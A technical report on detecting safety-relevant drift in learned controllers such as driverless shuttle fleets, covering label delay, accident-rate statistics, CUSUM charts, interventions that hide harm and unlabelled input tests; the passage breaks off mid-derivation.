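# Monitoring automated controllers for safety-relevant drift when accidents are rare and labels arrive late

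## What is monitored, and why the usual drift detectors need labels

An automated controller is software that repeatedly observes the state of a system and chooses actions on it. Controllers steer vehicles, hold chemical reactors at pressure, heat buildings and move goods through warehouses. This report covers controllers with at least one part that learned its behaviour from data. Monitoring such a controller for safety means checking, while it operates, whether it still causes harm as rarely as it did when its operator approved it.

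A controller can become less safe as the weather, traffic, machine parts or software change. This can go unnoticed because accidents are rare and some harm is discovered only weeks or months after the decision that caused it. *Drift* is a change over time in the data that a system receives. Most well-known drift detectors count mistakes, so someone must first determine which decisions were mistakes.

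### The controller, its safety outcome and a fleet of shuttles

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, writes a control loop as two equations:

$$u_k = g(x_k, x_{ref}, \theta), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).$$

For a vehicle, the state $x_k$ at step $k$ might hold its speed and the distance to the car ahead. The target is $x_{ref}$, the action (throttle or brake) is $u_k$, and the controller's learned parameters are $\theta$. The function $f$ represents the physical system, which engineers call the plant.

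Let X be everything the controller receives before it acts, and let Y be the safety outcome of the decision: 1 if it led to harm, 0 if it did not. A *label* is the confirmed value of Y. For a vehicle, the label may record a collision; for a reactor, a pressure excursion above the rated limit. It may also record a crack that an inspector finds in a pipe months later. In that case, one label covers thousands of earlier decisions, with no clear way to determine how much each contributed. The *label delay* is the time between a decision and its confirmed label. *Risk* is the expected loss per decision or per hour, here usually the probability of an unsafe outcome.

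In this invented example, an operator runs 1,000 driverless shuttles, each on the road for 4,000 hours a year. A learned controller sets each shuttle's speed and its gap to the vehicle in front, and the operator updates the controller every week. The safe limit is one injury collision per million hours. Severe near misses, meaning events that cross a stated danger threshold without becoming an accident, happen once per thousand hours.

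The fleet drives 4 million hours a year. At exactly the limit, it would average four injury collisions and about 4,000 severe near misses a year. It drives about 77,000 hours between controller updates, and at the limit it would average 0.077 injury collisions in that time. Most versions of the controller will therefore be replaced without having had an injury collision, even if they are several times worse than the limit.

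### Virtual, real and harmful drift

The usual way to sort changes starts from the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. As *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) sets out, it splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

The first factor describes how often each situation occurs, the second how likely harm is in a given situation.

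*Virtual drift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a program that recognises cars in pictures. When the weather changes, the program receives different pictures, but what counts as a car stays the same. *Real drift* is a change in P(Y|X). *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper reader whose interests change while the supply of articles does not, so the same article gets a different response. P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change together, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) lists as a separate category called mixture drift.

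*Harmful drift* is any change, virtual or real, that raises risk above a stated limit. For example, a cyclist might ride on the first frosty morning exactly as she did in September. Ice is as slippery as before, so only P(X) has changed, but her chance of a fall may now exceed what she would accept.

Harm thus cuts across the division into virtual and real, because risk is an average over both factors. Suppose, for this comparison only, that the shuttles spend 5% of their hours on wet roads, and that they have 0.5 injury collisions per million hours in the dry and 5 in the wet. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.725 per million hours, which is inside the limit. Four different changes to these numbers give four different combinations:

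| Change | Risk per million hours | Type of drift | Above the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet hours fall from 5% to 2% | 0.590 | virtual | no |
| Wet hours rise from 5% to 20% | 1.400 | virtual | yes |
| Dry-road rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.820 | real | no |
| Wet-road rate rises from 5 to 15 | 1.225 | real | yes |

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* warns that virtual drift can raise a model's error even though P(Y|X) has not changed. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) holds that virtual drift may need no handling, whereas real drift calls for retraining. That is sound if the model performs about equally well in all situations, since it then does not matter which ones are most common, but a learned controller seldom does. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that alarms should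 separate harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than real drift from virtual drift. In one of their benign cases, the data form two well-separated clusters, one for each class, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. By Bayes' rule this also changes P(Y|X), so strictly it is a real drift, but a model that separates the clusters well continues to do so.

Another reason not to build a safety case on the virtual/real division is that it depends on what the controller measures. If worn brake pads lengthen a shuttle's stopping distance and no sensor measures the wear, the same speed and gap now carry a higher chance of a collision, so the drift is real. If X includes a wear sensor, the same change is a shift towards inputs with high wear readings, so the drift is virtual, even though the danger to passengers is the same.

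The stated limit also needs a period over which risk is averaged. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the risk after deployment with the risk measured beforehand plus a tolerance, though they note that a fixed threshold, such as the shuttles' one collision per million hours, also works. When the data keep changing, they track the *running risk*, the average since monitoring began. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the same average to define harmful shift in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. This average responds slowly to change. If the shuttles ran for two years at 0.5 collisions per million hours and the rate then jumped to 1.5, the running risk would take another two years to reach the limit of 1. An operator who updates the controller weekly will want the limit to apply to recent risk.

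### Three places where change begins

In a control loop, change can begin in the environment, in the controlled equipment, or in the controller's own updates.

The most obvious source of drift is the environment, which changes with the seasons, roadworks and new kinds of vehicle. Fox Business, in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), reported that the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for standing water without coming to a full stop. The report does not describe any drift, but a fleet with that weakness is less safe in a wet month than in a dry one, even if its software stays the same.

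The sensors that supply a controller's inputs age and fail. If a shuttle's distance sensor begins to read 10% too long, a displayed gap of 22 metres is really 20 metres. The streets have not changed, but the same reading now goes with a worse outcome. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* that sensor drift, outright sensor failure and accumulating noise can each ruin a competent controller, typically when no expert is available to supply correct labels.

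Updates to the controller differ from the other two because they move both factors at once. Write $\pi(u \mid x)$ for the controller's *policy*, the probability that it chooses action $u$ on input $x$. The chance of harm on that input is

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x, u),$$

so a new policy changes P(Y|X) even if the road, the vehicle and everyone else on the street behave exactly as before. A new policy also leads to different states. A shuttle that keeps a shorter gap will spend more of its time close behind other vehicles, and P(X) moves as well.

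Lippi derives this second effect for a neural network that runs on top of a conventional stabilising controller. If the learned parameters are off by $\tilde\theta$, the states settle roughly $(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde\theta$ away from their correct values. $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the next state, and $\Phi$ measures how much of a deviation carries over from one step to the next. With a single state variable and a carry-over of 0.9, a constant error that adds one centimetre per step leads to a displacement of ten centimetres. This approximation, which holds near the normal operating point, explains how a small parameter change can take a controller noticeably away from the data on which its operator tested it.

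Other road users also react to the controller's behaviour. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) study a vehicle that predicts how others will move and keeps a safety margin based on past prediction errors. Once it uses the margin, others react to its more cautious driving, and the past errors no longer describe the traffic. They propose collecting new data under the new behaviour, recomputing the margin and repeating. They prove that this process converges if the margin's sensitivity to the traffic, multiplied by the traffic's sensitivity to the margin, is below one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly shows that a safety threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next and needs a correction for how far the two policies differ. The shuttles' reference data therefore describe the running controller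 for at most a week.

A safety monitor has to count updates as shifts, because a passenger's risk is the same wherever the change began. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It covers shifts in the starting conditions, the observations, the way hardware and software carry out the policy, the dynamics and the reward, but excludes changes that come only from learning. This suits its purpose of testing how well a learner copes with outside disturbances. In some cases, though, the update itself is in doubt. US investigators want to know whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the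 violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

### Error-rate detectors and the supply of labels

An error-rate detector raises an alarm when recent mistakes are significantly more frequent than past ones. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes et al., 2026) describes the main designs. The Page-Hinkley test adds up deviations until they pass a threshold, ADWIN tests for a significant change in the average, and DDM puts a confidence band around the error rate. DDM is the easiest to follow by hand. After $n$ decisions with error rate $p$, it computes $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, stores the values of $p$ and $s$ at which $p+s$ was lowest, and signals drift when the current $p+s$ exceeds $p_{min}+3s_{min}$. If $p+s$ was lowest after 100 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, $p_{min}$ is 0.05 and $s_{min}$ is 0.0049. The threshold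 is then about 0.065, and DDM signals drift when the running error rate reaches roughly 6%.

Counting those mistakes requires labels, so $p$ does not change until labels arrive, whatever is happening on the road. In one experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector needed 1,300 samples to find a real drift with prompt labels, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. Detection time increased by exactly the length of the label delay.

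The error rate can also rise because the mix of classes changes, if the model errs more often on one class than on another. Prati and Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts*, point out that such a change may set off DDM or ADWIN. They treat these alarms as spurious because the model has not deteriorated. That is reasonable when deciding whether to retrain, but for safety monitoring the alarm is correct if the additional errors take risk over the limit.

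How bad the wait for labels is depends on how they arrive. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, sort data streams by whether labels come at once or late, and for all items or only some. An item whose label never comes counts as one with an infinite delay. Applied to controllers, this gives four situations:

- *Immediate labels.* A pressure sensor records an excursion the moment it happens.
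- *Delayed labels.* Every decision gets its answer in the end, for instance at the next inspection or when a hospital confirms an injury.
- *Partial labels.* Only some decisions ever get an answer, typically those that a reviewer had time to examine.
- *Absent labels.* No answers come during operation, and the operator has only those from testing before launch.

Partial labels are risky to rely on when the controller influences which ones are missing. Prati and Faria mention lenders, who learn whether a loan goes bad only for the applicants they accepted. Similarly, if an emergency brake overrides a shuttle's learned controller, nobody finds out what the controller's chosen action would have led to, so the labels are missing for the most dangerous moments.

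A collision record gives every hour a label, but an hour without a report counts as safe only provisionally, until late reports have had time to arrive. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of its crash record through the end of March, a lag of twelve weeks. With the same lag, the shuttle operator's analysis would describe a controller that had since been updated twelve times. The choice of outcome matters just as much. According to The Straits Times, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes, so a monitor that counted only crashes would have marked all of those hours as safe. California's regulator barred the cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones.

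Cerqueira and colleagues call monitoring performance impractical when labels take long to arrive. The alternatives they list track quantities that are available immediately, such as the distribution of the inputs or of the model's predictions, on the assumption that a change there hints at a loss of performance. But inputs may change harmlessly, as in the shuttles' drier season, and a real drift that leaves the input distribution P(X) unchanged cannot show up in the inputs.

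## How long the accident record takes to show a change

Before building a more complex monitor, an operator can calculate whether counting accidents would be enough. The calculation needs only the accident rate at the safe limit, the size of the increase worth detecting, and the hours the fleet drives.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that collisions happen independently, at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is then $e^{-rn}$. If a particular $r$ makes that probability smaller than 5%, a clean record counts against that $r$, and the operator can reject it with 95% confidence. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so a record of $n$ hours without a collision supports the claim

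$$r < \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

The shuttles' limit is one injury collision per million hours. To show that the fleet is within it, the operator needs three million hours without an injury collision, which takes nine months of driving. One collision in that time raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. A fleet whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of driving nine months without an injury collision, and it needs about nine million hours, more than two years, for an even chance of showing that it is within the limit.

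A week without an injury collision, about 77,000 hours of driving, rules out only rates above 39 per million hours, which is 39 times the limit. A version with a rate ten times the limit would still have no injury collisions in 46% of weeks.

The nine-month figure is also valid only if the rate is constant. In a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the inference is valid only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The shuttle operator changes its controller every week, so nine months without an accident would be evidence about the average of some 39 controllers, most of them retired. The newest could be much worse than that average.

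### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Software engineers made this argument about aircraft long before it was applied to driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, models a program that receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with probability $p$. Over $t$ hours, the probability of at least one failure is about $1 - e^{-Ktp}$. Life-critical systems are commonly required to have a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to one failure in about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing one copy of the system would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce that failure, and testing ten thousand copies at once would take 114 years.

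They then examine two ways of shortening the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement at ten inputs per second, and the wait for the 23rd bug alone would be about 340,000 years. The other is to test faster than real time. This helps with systems that act rarely, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and somebody still has to check each answer. They add in a footnote that if the failure probability changes over time, as it can under drift, a tester has to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

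*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly argues that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond what engineers can achieve or demonstrate. However, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that following a standard without quantifying reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. The difficulty is also smaller for the shuttles, because their limit of $10^{-6}$ per hour is 10,000 times less strict than the aircraft requirement and a large fleet can test it within a year. Butler and Finelli would class this limit as moderate reliability.

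Road deaths fall between those two cases. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate. They concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so developers could not prove safety by test driving before selling the cars. Paddock told GlobalSpec that, at the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

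By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it now covers Kalra and Paddock's distance in about sixteen months. Kalra and Paddock were right that no developer could drive that far before deployment, since Waymo drove these miles while carrying passengers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes on their own.

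Through March 2026, Waymo reported no crash with a serious injury or worse in three of its five areas, and for each it gave the difference from human drivers as minus 100%. To help interpret these results, the last column below shows the rule of three applied to Waymo's mileage.

| Area | Million miles | Serious-injury crashes | Human benchmark, per million miles | Highest rate the record leaves open |
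|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

The clean record is strong evidence in Los Angeles but weaker evidence in Atlanta, where cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of the same result. Waymo publishes confidence intervals for its comparisons, and Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its benchmark comparisons because the company had driven too little there.

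### The time it takes to detect a rise

Detecting that a rate has risen is a different task from showing that it is low, and a standard tool for it is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Let $t$ be the limit and $r$ the drifted rate that the monitor is meant to detect. Each hour, the chart adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that hour's events under $r$ and their probability under $t$. A collision adds $\ln(r/t)$ and an hour without one subtracts about $r - t$. Whenever the sum drops below zero, the chart resets it to zero, so that years of good driving cannot produce a large negative sum that hides a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

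If the true rate has risen to $r$, the average gain per hour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart:

$$kl(r,t) = r\ln\frac{r}{t} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-t} \;\approx\; r\ln\frac{r}{t} - r + t.$$

With a threshold of $\ln A$, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $A$ hours when the fleet runs exactly at the limit. To first order, the time needed to detect the rise is the threshold divided by the average gain:

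$$\text{detection time} \approx \frac{\ln A}{kl(r,t)}.$$

For a doubling, $r = 2t$ and $kl$ is $(2\ln 2 - 1)\,t \approx 0.386\,t$. Suppose the shuttle operator accepts one false alarm in ten fleet-years, so that $A$ is 40 million hours and $\ln A$ is 17.5. Detecting a doubling from one to two collisions per million hours then takes 17.5 / 0.000000386, or about 45 million hours, which is 11 years at 4 million hours a year. Detecting a tenfold rise, for which $kl$ is about $14t$, takes 1.25 million hours, or just under four months.

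Severe near misses happen a thousand times as often as collisions at the limit, so the same calculation gives 45,000 operating hours to detect a doubling, which accumulate in about four days. However, near misses may not be a reliable substitute for collisions, since the two rates need not rise together.

The 11-year figure is suspect, because an alarm that went off at random once every ten years would, on average, go off sooner. The formula is loose for rare events because $A$ counts every hour as a chance for a false alarm, whereas a chart can alarm only in an hour with a collision. With a threshold of 17.5, the shuttles' chart would raise a false alarm far less often than once in ten years. The operator can lower the threshold until false alarms at the limit come once in ten years on average. For a doubling of collisions, that threshold is about 2.6. The last column gives the exact result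 with the lowered threshold, for a chart that stands at zero when the rise begins.

| Change to detect | First-order formula | Threshold tuned to one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Injury collisions double | 45 million hours (11 years) | 4.8 million hours (14 months) |
| Injury collisions rise tenfold | 1.25 million hours (4 months) | 0.34 million hours (1 month) |
| Severe near misses double | 45,000 hours (4 days) | 22,000 hours (2 days) |

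The formula is useful for a quick check. If it gives a few days, the signal is fast enough and the exact calculation is unnecessary. If it gives years, the operator should do the exact calculation before rejecting the signal. For the shuttles, collision counting is too slow to check weekly updates by either calculation. Fourteen months covers about sixty versions of the controller, and an alarm at the end of that period would not identify which version caused the rise.

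For Waymo's fleet, the same calculation gives very different detection times for different outcomes. Through March the fleet had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, or nearly three a week at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports. With the same allowance of one false alarm in ten years, a tuned chart would detect a doubling of that rate in about five weeks. A chart of serious-injury crashes would need about a year and a half to detect a doubling, because those crashes are much rarer. Waymo had 47 fewer of them than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%, which implies only about three in 220.6 million miles. An exact 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be a fifth of the estimate or almost three times as high.

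Waymo's published rates are averages since launch, so they respond as slowly as the running risk does. Between the March and June editions, the injury-crash rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles. If Waymo did not revise earlier counts, the difference implies about 25 injury crashes in the second quarter's 50.7 million miles, or about 0.5 per million. If the rate had instead doubled to 1.42 in that quarter, the published average would have risen only to about 0.84, and a reader could mistake the doubling for a modest increase over the company's whole history.

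### Waiting for the labels

These times count only driving. Label delay adds to them, and it makes up a larger share of the wait when the driving time is short. With the twelve weeks that Waymo takes to publish, the shuttles' record would take 17 months instead of 14 to show a doubling. A tenfold rise would take nearly four months instead of one, and most of that would be label delay. If the operator can establish the outcome of only some events, the driving time grows too.

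A small simulation by Gomes and colleagues shows how late labels harm a system that tries to repair itself. They generated 100,000 labelled examples with AGRAWAL, a standard program for producing artificial data, and abruptly changed the rule linking inputs to labels after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 examples. An ensemble of ten models classified the examples, using the ADWIN detector to decide when to discard a model and start again. With immediate labels, the detections clustered right after each change, apart from a few stray signals. When every label arrived 10,000 examples late, the detections also came about 10,000 examples later, so the ensemble kept making decisions under the old rule for 40% of the time between one change and the next. During these periods, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than random guessing between two equally common classes. The simulation is older and uses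 artificial data, but its result agrees with the newer delayed-label experiment in *What Changed?*.

Real labels also arrive with different delays, and those for the most serious crashes can take the longest. Waymo uses the police report, which it has to request, to determine whether a crash caused serious injury. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo records the crash as "unknown" in the data. The latest quarter can therefore look safer than it was.

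Independent checks take longer still. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the US insurers' research body, published a study that found Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Clubic reports that the study covered 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, so even its newest data were about a year and a half old. The study also found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' across all areas but 4% higher in Austin. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

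### Harm that somebody prevented

More driving and faster paperwork cannot recover an accident that never happened because something stepped in. Suppose that the learned controller creates dangerous situations at a rate $d$, and that an emergency brake resolves a share $b$ of them. The collision rate is then

$$\text{collision rate} = d\,(1-b).$$

Let $d$ be one per thousand hours and $b$ be 99.9%, so the fleet is at its limit of one collision per million hours. The operator then fits a better brake that resolves 99.96%, but over the same months the controller deteriorates and $d$ doubles to two per thousand hours. The collision rate falls to 0.8 per million hours. The accident record correctly shows that passengers are safer, but it doesn't show that the controller has become worse or that the fleet now depends much more on the brake. If ice or a worn part later returned the brake to 99.9%,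 the collision rate would rise to two per million hours.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner, and other researchers found that deaths in hospital fell. But when the system correctly flags a patient and a doctor then saves them, the prediction looks wrong in the raw data. Prevention has the opposite effect on a controller's record, where it makes a bad controller look better.

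An obvious remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, because nobody altered their outcomes. The difficulty is that these are mostly the patients whom the model considered low-risk, and the selection changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Feng and colleagues therefore compare outcomes among untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. If 20% of untreated patients with a prediction of 20% used to deteriorate and now 35% do, the model has drifted, however many others received treatment. They show that this comparison remains valid under either of two conditions:

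- Among patients with the same prediction, and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitor includes, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
- Untreated patients do differ from the rest, for instance because doctors notice something that is not in the data, but the size of the difference stays constant, so that it cancels out when the monitor compares one period with another.

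Their monitor is a form of CUSUM whose threshold they recompute as data arrive. In simulations, its false-alarm rate approached the intended 10% once it had enough data from before the monitoring period. They then varied how strongly doctors relied on the model. In one setting, doctors treated nearly every patient above 50% predicted risk and almost no one below it. When the change in risk was concentrated among the highest-risk patients, this heavy reliance substantially delayed detection, because few of those patients went untreated. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, reliance had little effect on the delay.

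An automatic brake that triggers at a fixed level of estimated danger resembles that extreme setting, so while the brake works, drift that occurs only in the most dangerous situations does not appear in the collision data.

The second condition can also fail just as the drift begins. A doctor who suspects that the model has deteriorated may start giving more weight to signs that it ignores, which changes who goes untreated. In the simulated worst case, this cut the monitor's chance of detecting the drift by 30%. Human supervisors of a vehicle fleet might well react similarly and step in earlier once they distrust the software.

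Retraining also affects how long detection takes. After a large simulated shift, the median alarm came 80 observations later for a continually retrained model than for a fixed one, and after a small shift the chart alarmed in fewer than half of the runs. Feng and colleagues report that the update often restored the model's accuracy before the chart raised an alarm. They also warn against using the same outcomes to update the model and to monitor it, since this creates a bias of its own. For the shuttles, that means setting aside some of the outcome data for monitoring before each weekly update.

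An operator can also find out what would have happened without the intervention by withholding it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts, and notes that hospitals find them hard to implement. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a trial that tests whether a model's actions change outcomes at all. An operator could repeat this trial at regular intervals, using a fixed number of decisions each time.

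Neither is an option for an emergency brake, because an operator cannot switch it off on a random tenth of its shuttles to count the collisions. The operator can instead log every activation, along with the speed, the gap and the action the learned controller had chosen. In the example above, that log would show $d$ rising from 4,000 to 8,000 activations a year while the number of collisions fell.

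## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

The shuttles record their inputs every hour they drive: speeds, gaps, camera images and the state of the road. These data cost almost nothing and are available long before the collision record can show a rise in collisions. An *input test* compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain.

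### How an input test works

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that most input tests share. The operator keeps a reference window of inputs from a period when the controller was acceptably safe, and a current window of the latest inputs. The detector computes a single number, the distance between the two windows, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

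A fixed reference window always holds the same old data, so a summer reference for the shuttles would lead to alarms every winter. A sliding reference window holds the data that just left the current window. It adapts to the seasons, but it also adapts to slow deterioration, which may then never produce a large distance. Larger windows reduce noise but take longer to fill with new data. None of the papers Lukats and colleagues reviewed explains how to choose a window size that represents a stable period.

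For a single quantity such as speed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to measure the distance. For each value, the test computes the share of readings at or below it in each window, and the distance $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares. If each window holds $n$ independent readings from the same distribution, $D$ exceeds $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ at most about 5% of the time, so that value can serve as the threshold.

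Suppose the shuttle operator records whether each hour was wet or dry. $D$ is then the difference between the two windows' shares of wet hours. With 1,000 hours in each window, the threshold is 0.061. A rise in wet hours from 5% to 20% gives a $D$ of 0.15 and sets off an alarm, while a fall from 5% to 2% gives 0.03 and does not. With 10,000 hours in each window, the threshold drops to 0.019 and the fall to 2% also sets off an alarm, even though it lowers the risk from 0.725 to 0.59 injury collisions per million hours. With enough data, the test detects any change in the share of wet hours, including harmless ones.

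The threshold also assumes independent readings, but vehicles driving near each other share the same weather. If the fleet serves one city, its 77,000 hours of driving in a week cover at most 168 different hours of weather. A test that treats them as 77,000 independent readings will raise an alarm at almost every change in the weather.

When there are many inputs, the operator can run one test for each and divide the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 inputs and 10,000 readings, the threshold for each rises from 0.019 to 0.029. But separate tests miss changes in how the inputs vary together. If the shuttles used to keep long gaps at high speed and now keep them at low speed, the distributions of speed and gap can both stay the same while the driving becomes more dangerous. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, note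 that people can hardly spot such a change in correlation without a machine's help.

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares all the inputs together. It measures the similarity of two inputs $a$ and $b$ with a function such as $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With reference inputs $x$ and current inputs $z$, the squared distance is

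$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x,x') + \text{mean } k(z,z') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x,z).$$

If the inputs have not changed, a reference input resembles a current input as much as it resembles another reference input, and the terms cancel on average. To set the threshold, the operator mixes the two windows, splits them at random, recomputes the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The threshold is the distance that only 5% of the random splits exceed.

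This takes a lot of computation, because every split requires comparing every input with every other. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* proposes a version that needs less. It cuts the training, reference and current data into batches, measures how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a current batch, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. With 5,000 inputs in each set and 50 batches of 100, this needs about 25,000 times fewer comparisons than 1,000 random splits.

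A third approach is to train a classifier to tell the windows apart. The operator labels every reference input 0 and every current input 1, trains the classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the windows are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. On 2,000 held-out inputs, guessing would score above about 51.8% only 5% of the time. The operator can also check which input features the classifier relied on, which gives a first clue to what has changed.

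The classifier approach matches Hinder and colleagues' definition of drift, in which a stream drifts exactly when its data depend on time. In real drift, the outcome still depends on time once the input is known, so testing for it requires outcome data.

### What an operator can conclude from an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the two windows come from different distributions. The 5% is the probability of an alarm when the inputs have not changed, so a weekly test would average 2.6 false alarms a year in a stable city. A safety monitor instead needs *false-alarm control*, a stated limit on how often, or with what probability, it alarms while risk is acceptable. An input test cannot provide this, because a large enough change in the weather will set it off whether the roads have become safer or more dangerous.

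*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) defines a process as safe if its risk stays within the limit, however its inputs change. Under that definition, a change in the inputs alone can never justify a risk alarm.

In Cao's experiments with 2018 US census survey data, a larger shift in the inputs did not always mean a larger error. A model trained to predict income from Californian records was wrong on 17.1% of new Californian records. Cao set the error limit at 20.1% and used a rescaled distance between averages to measure how far the inputs elsewhere had moved from California's. The distance was 0.682 for South Dakota and 0.761 for Washington, DC, but the model's error rose to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in DC.

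To obtain a harmful change with no input shift, Cao kept the Californian inputs and reversed the model's result on a random 15% of records, so that correct predictions became errors and errors became correct. Together with California itself, this fills all four combinations:

| | Risk within the limit of 20.1% | Risk above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs unchanged** | California, 17.1% | California with 15% of results reversed, 27.0% |
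| **Inputs shifted** | Washington, DC, 14.9% | South Dakota, 27.8% |

A perfect input test would raise an alarm in both cells of the bottom row and neither cell of the top row, so its result would be wrong about risk in DC and in the altered California.

The shift scores were even closer for a second model, which predicted commuting times. Alaska's inputs scored 2.246 and North Dakota's 2.256, but the model's error was 29.0% in Alaska and 43.5% in North Dakota, so only North Dakota exceeded the 34.4% limit. Both tasks compare places rather than periods, and Cao chose the places partly by their error rates, so the examples show that all four cells can occur but not how common each one is.

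### Two worlds with the same inputs

Even a better distance would not detect harm that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a supplier delivers seat belts with faulty locks, which double the share of collisions that injure someone. The shuttles have 0.725 injury collisions per million hours with sound belts (world A) and 1.45 with faulty belts (world B), which is over the limit. They drive the same way on the same streets in both worlds, so the controller's inputs have the same distribution and only P(Y|X) differs.

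Now take any monitor that uses only inputs. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be all the inputs so far, let $U$ be any random numbers the monitor uses, and let $\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n,U)$ equal 1 if it raises an alarm. The probability of an alarm in world A is

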